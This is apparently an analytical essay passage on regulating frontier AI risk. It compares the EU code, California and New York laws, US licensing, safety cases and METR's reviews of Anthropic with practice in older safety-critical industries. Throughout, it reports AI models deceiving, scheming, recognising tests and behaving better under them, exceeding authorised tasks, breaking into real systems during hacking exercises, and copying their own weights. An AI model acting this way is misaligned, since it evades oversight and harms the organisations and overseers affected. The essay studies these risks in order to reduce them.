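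Companies must also assign responsibility for risk. The code suggests that the executive who monitors risk should not also run research or product development. This separation would have been useful at Uber before the Tempe crash. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) gives companies a checklist for assigning responsibility and traces the measures to practice in other safety-critical industries.

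### Reporting incidents

The deadline for a first report depends on the harm, and runs from when the company learns that its model was involved:

| Harm | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

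Companies must later supply a root cause analysis and report any related pattern of near misses. But the deadlines apply to serious incidents, so a near miss on its own doesn't trigger them. It may only require the company to update its Model Report. The authority would learn more from regular counts of near misses.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Before August 2026 the European Commission depended largely on AI companies' voluntary cooperation. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that OpenAI volunteered access while the Commission was still pressing Anthropic for access to Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. On 2 August the Commission gained the power to demand information and access to models, require companies to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

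In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls technical discussions with companies the "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where discussions are not enough. On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, counts more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions.

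The Commission's tone then hardened. On 11 September a spokesman said it was time for providers to "get their house in order", and mentioned recalls as an option in extreme cases (full statement in Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). So, months after the break-ins, the main regulator still lacked the incident count it would need to calculate a rate.

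In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups and several researchers argue that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about test results and computing power, which takes specialists. The AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The chairs had recommended 100 for that unit. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also reports a panel of 60 independent experts and a secure channel for whistleblowers, which the chairs had also requested.

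### The missing formal standards

Europe's formal AI standards come from JTC 21, a joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. In 2023 the European Commission asked for standards on high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The committee missed the April 2025 deadline. The EU has since postponed the rules that depend on these standards until December 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

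These standards would not settle the rules for frontier AI anyway, because they cover particular uses of AI rather than the general-purpose models covered by the code. In the third draft, the chairs described the code as a possible bridge to a harmonised standard, one that companies could follow to show compliance with the Act. Given JTC 21's delays, the code will probably have to stand in for such a standard for several more years.

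International standards have a similar gap. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that the ISO/IEC standards on AI risk (23894) and AI management systems (42001), both from 2023, mainly address AI built for one task. Both are rules about process, so a company could have exemplary procedures under 42001 and still release a dangerous model. NIST, the American standards agency, published a voluntary guide to the risks of generative AI in 2024. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, issues more specific technical guidance that it can update quickly.

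Pistillo proposes listing the smaller abilities a model needs before it can do something dangerous, and agreeing on tests for them. This would suit standards bodies better than writing another management standard. To scheme against its developers, for example, a model might first have to recognise when it is being tested. Developers could measure such abilities long before a disaster, much as car makers can count the wrong predictions that come before false braking. But if a model can become dangerous without one of the listed abilities, a test that doesn't find that ability is falsely reassuring.

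### California and New York

Two American states now require AI companies to have their own safety plans. The main duties in California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, apply to developers with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue whose models took over 10^26 calculations to train. Each developer must publish a framework explaining how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, tests its models against them, reduces the risk and protects the model weights. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident.

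With each new frontier model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessment and describe what part outside evaluators played. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, which partly covers the gap that Torchio and Goodger see in Europe. The law sets no maximum risk. A company can be fined up to a million dollars per violation for failing to publish a framework, making false statements about risk, or not following its own framework.

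Companies have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But a model escaping its developer's control generally counts as a critical safety incident only if somebody is hurt, so the July break-ins might not have qualified. From 2027 the office must publish an annual summary of the reports without naming the companies, which would be a modest start on a shared failure record.

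New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours for incident reports. It also creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor removed this ban, which was the closest either state had come to a goal-based rule.

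### Licensing without a licence

At the federal level, by contrast, a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic could not restore them until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) calls the result licensing in practice.

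The government can therefore stop a product before the public uses it, which American car regulators cannot do. But a licensing system normally has published criteria, and in November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Reactor designers could work to a published temperature limit, but an AI developer in the United States can't design a model to meet a limit it hasn't seen. Outsiders also can't tell whether the government treats companies alike.

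### OpenAI shelves a model

All these arrangements rely heavily on the companies' own frameworks. Anthropic published the first in 2023. Sixteen companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to write one, and 17 Chinese developers made similar commitments. Under these frameworks, as Pistillo describes them, a company decides in advance which abilities would be too dangerous without further safeguards. If a model reaches one of those abilities, the company must add safeguards or stop.

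A threshold of this kind is a goal-based rule that the company writes for itself. Its value depends on whether two people with the same test results would reach the same verdict. Pistillo reports that critics found OpenAI's early wording, "meaningfully improved assistance" in making certain weapons, open to different readings. The thresholds also became outdated quickly. OpenAI wrote its first framework in December 2023, when its best public model was GPT-4. The framework didn't cover the scheming that testers found in o1 a year later.

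But a company's threshold can stop a product. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. Giving up a planned release is fairly good evidence that OpenAI takes its tests seriously.

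In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. To judge whether the newer model was safer, an outsider would need to know the threshold, the tests and both models' scores. Repeated attempts also make a pass less convincing. In a hypothetical case where an unacceptable model has a 10% chance of passing by luck, a company that tests five such models independently has a 41% chance that at least one will pass. The developers may also have trained the later versions, knowingly or not, to do well on the tests that the first one failed.

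If a model behaved the same way in testing as in use, 3,000 test tasks without deception would show with 95% confidence, by the rule of three, that it deceives people in fewer than one task in 1,000. If users gave it ten million tasks a day, it could still deceive people up to 10,000 times a day. But a model that recognises when it is being tested may behave differently in use, like the truck engines that passed their laboratory test.

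### The rules side by side

| Instrument | Kind of rule | Who sets the acceptance criterion | Who can stop a release | Who receives incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Mostly process; a broad goal and some prescribed security measures | The company | The company; the Commission can restrict or recall a model | The AI Office |
| SB 53 | Process and publication | The company | The company | A state office, which will publish yearly summaries |
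| RAISE Act | Process and publication | The company | The company | A state office |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Process | The company | The company | No outside body |
| US federal arrangement | Case-by-case decisions | The government, without published criteria | The Commerce Department, through export controls | No published arrangement |
| Company framework | Goal-based | The company | The company | Managers, unless a law requires more |

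The EU comes closest to meeting the conditions that goal-based rules depend on. It has an authority that can demand the evidence and take a model off the market, and incident reports from different companies go to one office. But it lacks its own acceptance criterion. If one company accepts a one-in-a-million yearly chance of a disaster and another accepts one in a thousand, the AI Office has no stated limit to hold either to, so it has to argue that the second company's reasoning is unsound.

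California and New York depend more on publicity. Once a company has published its framework, journalists, competitors and employees can check whether it keeps its promises. This gives the company a reason to keep them, but also a reason to promise little, because a vague framework is hard to violate.

### What mature industries do differently

Ziosi and colleagues compared each stage of risk management for frontier AI with established safety standards. They cite a 2025 comparison by Ziosi and others that found gaps between frontier AI practice and mature standards in healthcare and other sectors. Ziosi also helped write such rules as a vice-chair for the EU code.

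ISO/IEC tell drafters to start from a product's intended use and the misuse they can reasonably foresee. A driverless car has an operational design domain and the cruise-level adviser for aircraft performs a single task, but a general-purpose model has no such boundary. What it can do depends on how people phrase their requests and what software they connect to it. Ziosi and colleagues find that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature and that most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically.

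The paper sorts the open problems into three groups: those where scientists disagree, those where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and those where people agree on what to do but don't do it. This distinction is useful to drafters because a standard can quickly fix poor implementation by making good practice compulsory, but it can't settle a scientific disagreement. A committee that votes on such a disagreement may only give the majority's guess official status.

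### The case for waiting

This is one reason some people think it is too early to standardise. The EU code gives them some support because it defines "best practice" as what providers of these models accept as best, so if all the leading companies test for deception badly, bad tests could become the norm. However, the code usually requires the "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond best practice. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges that the code's safety chapter sets a minimum standard well above what the industry was doing when the chapter was published.

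Detailed rules may also favour companies that can afford a compliance department. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025) called parts of the third draft concerning for smaller organisations. The final code lets small and medium-sized companies write shorter reports and ask the AI Office for help. The chairs drafted the chapter for only five to 15 providers, but they warned that hundreds of models could exceed the Act's computing threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to raise the threshold or find a better measure. If it does neither, a process designed for a few of the world's richest companies could apply to many much smaller ones.

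Waiting to write rules would let companies keep releasing models under whatever rules they chose. Revising the rules often is a better protection against writing them too early. The chairs recommended a review about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases, and the first review is due by 2027. Under the third draft, though, each company would have had to sign an update before it applied to that company, so a signatory could have declined a stricter version.

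## Frontier AI: expert risk estimates and safety cases in place of failure data

Under the European code, a company can estimate its model's risk as "moderate" and then decide for itself that moderate risk is acceptable. Researchers have been trying to give such judgements a firmer basis, mostly with the same substitutes for failure data that drafters of safety standards had already used for reactors, cars and aircraft.

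### Nine experts on one cyberattack

SaferAI, a French research organisation, has tried to estimate AI risk much as Rasmussen's team estimated reactor risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) models nine kinds of attack, from amateurs' fraudulent emails to espionage by the most capable states. In one, criminals break into a small company through its internet-facing software, steal its data, encrypt its files and demand a ransom.

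Each model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does. As an invented example, suppose 100 groups each make 50 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The yearly damage is $20 million. If AI raises every factor by half, an increase that would not look alarming in any one of them, the damage rises about fivefold, to about $101 million.

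An attack's chance of success is the product of the chances of its steps, as in a reactor's event tree. If an attack needs ten independent steps and the attacker has an 80% chance at each, it succeeds 11% of the time. If AI help raises each chance to 90%, it succeeds 35% of the time.

Murray and colleagues took the starting values from incident data, mostly from before criminals used AI widely. They then tied each factor to one of two sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, which they ranked by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws. For one of the nine scenarios, nine cybersecurity specialists judged how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks of a given difficulty. They used the two-round IDEA protocol.

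The estimates refer to a level of difficulty rather than a named model, so they can remain usable after current models are replaced. When a company releases a new model, an analyst only has to look up its score.

In seven of the nine scenarios, 2025 AI raised the expected damage above the starting value, and an AI that could solve every task raised it much further. All four factors contributed to the increase. But the nine experts disagreed far more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about probabilities, which can't exceed 100%. If one expert's figure for each of those three quantities is three times another's, their totals differ by a factor of 27. The disagreement also grew with the difficulty of the task, so the estimates are weakest for the more capable AI that regulators most need to know about. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions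 on the exact numbers for now. They published the numbers so that experts can see where their estimates differ, which a rating of "moderate" doesn't show.

To cover more than one scenario, they used language models to simulate experts. The simulated experts gave probabilities similar to those of the human experts, but lower totals and narrower ranges. Narrow ranges alone are not a reason to trust the estimates, since most of the human experts Colson and Cooke tested were also overconfident, and a language model trained on specialists' writing may repeat their mistakes.

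The scenarios have the same weakness as the AEC's list of reactor accidents. They are likely to miss new kinds of attack because Murray and colleagues favoured attacks that have already been common. Neither set of tasks tests how well an AI tricks people, although some of the scenarios depend on that ability. The tasks also can't measure how much further a model's abilities go once it solves all of them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20% of Cybench in early 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 60% seven months later.

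### Testing the forecasters

Cooke's method would give more weight to experts who do well on calibration questions, and there are many such questions to ask about cyber risk. An analyst could ask how many ransomware victims a national agency will count next quarter, what share of companies will fix a published flaw within a month, or how many tasks an unreleased model will solve. Asking about the results of an unpublished trial in which beginners attempt a simulated attack with and without AI would be even more relevant to the risk being estimated. There are far fewer calibration questions to ask about loss of control over a model.

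Forecasts of AI test scores have not been very accurate. In 2021, professional forecasters expected the best AI to solve about 13% of a well-known set of competition mathematics problems by the middle of 2022, but it solved 50%. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI specialists put the chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 8.6% on average, and generalists with excellent forecasting records put it at 2.3%. Two companies' models reached that standard in July 2025. AI can also arrive later than experts predict. In the 2010s, several car companies promised driverless cars for around 2020, and most of them were years too early.

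Companies also survey their own staff, who know the models best. Anthropic did this for its February 2026 risk report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the argument and found the survey too small and its questions too coarse (METR, 2026). It also noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and cited its own earlier research on the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such surveys. In a 2025 METR trial, for example, 16 experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower.

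METR still agreed that the risk was very low, mainly because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported since the release that the model had automated a whole field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone.

### Three arguments for releasing a model

A safety case can combine estimates like these with other evidence. Since 2024, researchers, notably at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), have sketched safety cases for frontier models. Most of their arguments are of three types, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, uses all of them against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend:

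| Argument | Anthropic's claim | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the ability | Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | The tests were too easy, or the model can do more than it showed |
| The model has no harmful aims | Severe hidden misalignment across a model's behaviour is very unlikely | The model behaves differently when it recognises a test |
| Safeguards hold | Catastrophic harm is likely to be mitigated | A safeguard stops working and nobody notices |

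Four kinds of evidence support the second claim: experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately tried to train misaligned models, the way Anthropic trained these models, and tests of their behaviour. The company judges that each alone makes hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and that together they make it "very unlikely". That is reasonable if the four can fail separately. Two methods that each miss one misaligned model in five will together miss only one in 25 if their failures are independent. But the second method adds nothing if both miss the same models because those models behave well whenever they are observed.

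The third kind of failure has already happened. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that a classifier that screens requests for help with chemical or biological weapons had a gap that no one noticed for eleven months. As a result, the company revised its earlier risk rating for these weapons.

### An inability argument from threat to test

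The simplest of the three arguments is that the model lacks the ability. Suppose a developer wants to show that its model can't help criminals attack small companies for ransom. It first lists what they would need from the model: finding a flaw in the company's software, writing a program that exploits it, and moving through the network to the valuable files. If the model can't do the first two, the criminals gain little.

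The developer then builds test tasks for these steps. It makes the tasks somewhat easier than a real attack, since a model that fails the easier version will presumably fail the real one. It gives the model good tools, many attempts and help from skilled testers, because criminals will have months to find the best way to use it. If the model still fails every task, the developer concludes that it adds no meaningful risk.

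By the rule of three, a model that fails all of 50 independent tasks has a success rate below 6%, with 95% confidence. But criminals need only one success, and at a rate of 6%, a group that attacked 100 companies would be almost certain to get into at least one. To show a rate below one in 1,000, the developer needs 3,000 tasks, all of which the model must fail, and good tasks take experts a long time to write.

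As models improve, they start to pass. This doesn't prove that they are dangerous, because the tasks were easier than a real attack, but the argument no longer works and the developer has to write harder tasks. In June 2026 METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find an upper limit to the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved before, and METR (2026) could not establish a limit. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, because it had seen Mythos 5 misread subtle instructions and pursue the wrong measures of success, and because the results fitted the general trend. These reasons are sensible, but they are expert judgement, which the test was supposed to make less necessary.

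### The safety engineers' objection

Specialists in older safety-critical industries find these safety cases strange. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object mainly that AI researchers write the case at the end. The developer tests a finished model, sees nothing bad happen, and argues that it is safe to release. Engineers do test what happens when an aircraft engine takes in a bird, but the engine is safe because of decisions they made throughout its design. A safety case should record those decisions and stay in use until the product is withdrawn. For a model that might help make weapons, it would cover the choice of training data and methods as well as the final test.

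Feakins and colleagues also find errors in how AI safety cases are constructed. One published template goes straight from the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks to test evidence, without explaining why the evidence supports the claim. Other researchers want a separate safety case for each stage of training, which could hide problems that arise between stages. Researchers who proposed safety cases for AI justified them by their record in other industries, but Feakins and colleagues reply that this justification fails if AI developers use the name without the methods.

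The criticism of timing is convincing, as the July break-ins during testing showed. But engine designers know from long experience which decisions prevent which failures, and AI developers mostly don't know this yet. Even a complete record of training choices could therefore prove little, like the paperwork for a neural network in an aircraft.

One of their objections seems less important. An early AI paper suggested writing a "risk case" alongside each safety case, to argue that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues answer that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, and that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea. This is true of the name Haddon-Cave proposed after the Nimrod crash, but the AI paper proposed a second, opposing document, which would directly counter the confirmation bias that worried Leveson.

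### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic has partly opened its risk arguments to outside criticism. METR has reviewed its risk reports since a pilot in 2025. In the pilot report, Anthropic called the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 very low but not negligible (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

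In METR's October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk as of July was low. They attributed this mainly to the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less to safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

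The reviewers relied mostly on the model's lack of ability, an argument that weakens as models improve. If the next model is much more capable, Anthropic can't reuse their conclusion and would have to rely on the other two arguments, which the reviewers found less convincing.

The review was light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or delete passages but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The veto right still weakens the review, because readers have to trust the two parties that it made no difference.

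In November METR published a second review after seeing far more internal data. The *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set itself as an early warning. Two informed parties with much the same evidence could therefore disagree about whether a threshold had been reached, the same difficulty critics had found in OpenAI's early wording.

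Better access also came with less public disclosure. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) lists which kinds of important evidence METR could and could not discuss. It adds that much of the deleted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so outsiders had good reason to want to see it. By contrast, the Lewis reviewers could object to the square root in the control-rod estimate because the Reactor Safety Study included the calculation.

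In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, argues that discussion of verification is premature. In Cotra's view, companies' safety claims are too vague to confirm or refute, and standards need a shared picture of the current risk, which doesn't exist. Cotra wants outside investigators to work like scientists, testing hypotheses about the risk and publishing as much of the evidence as they can. Competitors could then copy what works, independent scientists could contribute, and everyone could judge the investigators' work. Publication may also help rivals and attackers, and Cotra accepts that some secrecy is unavoidable. A regulator could reduce the conflict between transparency and secrecy by seeing the redacted evidence itself, as the EU's AI Office now has the power to do.

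### A failure rate set by the state

None of these reviews had a numerical limit to check against. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a two-stage scheme that would supply one. First, a public authority sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs to which it applies. Then a tester, who doesn't need to see inside the model, samples the system's behaviour and calculates an upper bound on its true failure rate. The system passes if the bound is below the limit.

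To sample a braking system that recognises obstacles, the tester takes one picture, makes many slightly altered copies, and records how strongly the network favours its highest-scoring wrong answer for each copy. The tester then fits a normal distribution (a bell curve) to these scores and calculates how often the network would choose a wrong answer. Averaging over many pictures gives a rate for a whole category of obstacle, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error of that average. For networks of 300 neurons, which are small enough for an exact calculation, the estimates came within 1% of the true values and took less than 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours.

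The first stage is the better half of the proposal because it has an elected government or its regulator set the acceptable level of risk. UL 4600, the European code and the two American state laws all leave that decision to the company. The second stage can work for a system with a narrow task, but it is harder to apply to the harms that frontier AI rules are meant to prevent.

By the rule of three, showing that a failure rate is below one in a million by counting failures takes three million trials without one. Fitting a bell curve to the scores takes fewer trials, because the curve extends beyond the scores the tester has seen. But the resulting estimate depends on the scores being normal in that unseen range. A normal variable lies more than five standard deviations above its average once in 3.5 million draws, while a common heavier-tailed distribution (Student's t with five degrees of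 freedom) does so about once in 1,500. A test of fit can only check the range where the samples fall. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the scores are not always normal, and give language models faced with typing errors as an example.

As Levy and Perl say, the method does not cover deliberate attacks. It treats failures as accidents, like a worn bearing. Suppose one wording in a million gets a model to explain how to make a pathogen. An ordinary user will almost never find that wording, but somebody who searches for it may, and can then use it every time and pass it on. The certified failure rate would still be correct for random requests, but it would be irrelevant to this kind of attack.

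The method counts only failures the tester can recognize, so it leaves out novel harms. A tester can tell when a car has failed to detect a pedestrian, but a model's answer to a chemistry question may look harmless and still supply the missing step in someone's harmful plan. A licensing authority could therefore reasonably use the method for parts of the system, such as measuring how often a screening program blocks legitimate requests, but it should not treat the certificate as an upper limit on catastrophic risk.

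### What does not carry over from the earlier cases

Some of this will improve with better tests, but frontier AI also lacks several conditions that made the substitutes for failure data work elsewhere. The developer of a driverless car can rule out driving in snow, but a general-purpose model has no such boundary, and its users keep changing their requests and the tools they connect to it after the safety assessment.

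Attackers study a model and change their methods when the developer repairs a weakness, whereas snow doesn't adapt to changes in a car. A safeguard based on an estimated attack rate can therefore make that estimate out of date.

The arithmetic of failure-free testing assumes that a system behaves the same way in use as under test. A pump cannot recognise a test, but an AI model may, and may then behave better than it would in use. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its report that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, by contrast, its models had been told that they were in a simulation, so they may have behaved worse than they would have in work they took to be real.

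Copies of a model can all fail together. Suppose 10,000 copies of an agent each have a one-in-10,000 chance of a serious error on any day. If the errors are independent, about one copy fails each day, and the developer soon learns of the problem. If a single trigger causes all the errors and appears on one day in 10,000, the average error rate is the same, but there is a 96% chance that the first year passes without an error. When the trigger does appear, all 10,000 copies fail at once. A single tsunami similarly caused three reactors to fail at Fukushima, but human drivers, whose crash statistics are the benchmark for cars, have no comparable shared cause of failure. The problem also affects supervision. Anthropic's risk report includes a review by Claude, which may share the blind spots of the models it is reviewing.

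Finally, the models change faster than reviewers can assess them. METR's two reviews covered models as they stood on 15 July but appeared 14 and 16 weeks later. New versions arrive within weeks, so a thorough review may describe a model that customers have already stopped using.

### What does carry over

Restricting scope still works if the limits apply to a model's connections rather than its subject matter. In 2026 AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access, which was then its normal practice. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI no longer gives internet access by default. The break-ins in Anthropic's own tests happened because a configuration mistake in exercises from a single outside partner left the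 models connected to the internet. A standards committee could already require testers to cut such exercises off from the internet and check the separation before each run. An inspector could verify this without having to determine the model's aims.

Staged release can also be applied to AI. In *Will AI Harm Us?*, Skorburg (2026) contrasts AI agents, which reach the public highly capable but unreliable, with Waymo's early taxis, which had safety drivers and were restricted to part of sunny suburban Phoenix. A developer could likewise release a new agent to 1% of its customers first. If all copies share a trigger for failure, it would then affect only those customers' copies. Staged release does not address harm during testing or inside the company, and it does not work for a model whose weights anybody can download, because the developer can't take them back.

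An AI company can attach safety performance indicators to the claims in its safety case, as under UL 4600. If it claims that its classifier screens all dangerous requests, it can send the classifier a few forbidden test requests every day along each route that customers use, and treat the claim as false if one gets through. This check might have exposed the eleven-month gap within days. For claims about automated research, METR has recommended that Anthropic report further evidence that could be a leading indicator of AI progress.

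Incident reports are also valuable, but someone has to find the incidents first. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test transcripts and found three break-ins. It missed a group of transcripts containing a fourth, which the company found only while collecting material for METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a later search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Dividing four by 481 million would give a meaningless rate, because most of those transcripts probably came from tasks where no break-in was possible. A useful report would state how many times a model had the opportunity to break in. AISI's figures do yield a rate, 21% (95% interval roughly 10% to 36%), but only for one exercise with the usual cyber safeguards switched off.

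Scheduled revision needs the most adjustment. The chairs of the European code recommended a review every two years, which may suit the general text, but developers will release many generations of models between reviews. The parts that depend on a model's abilities need to expire when those abilities reach a set level, rather than on a fixed date. For example, a safety case that relies on a model failing certain tasks could lapse automatically when a new version solves a stated share of them. The developer would then have to write harder tasks or defend its safeguards. Rules for reactors and cars rarely needed such a condition, because their parts do not become more capable between inspections.
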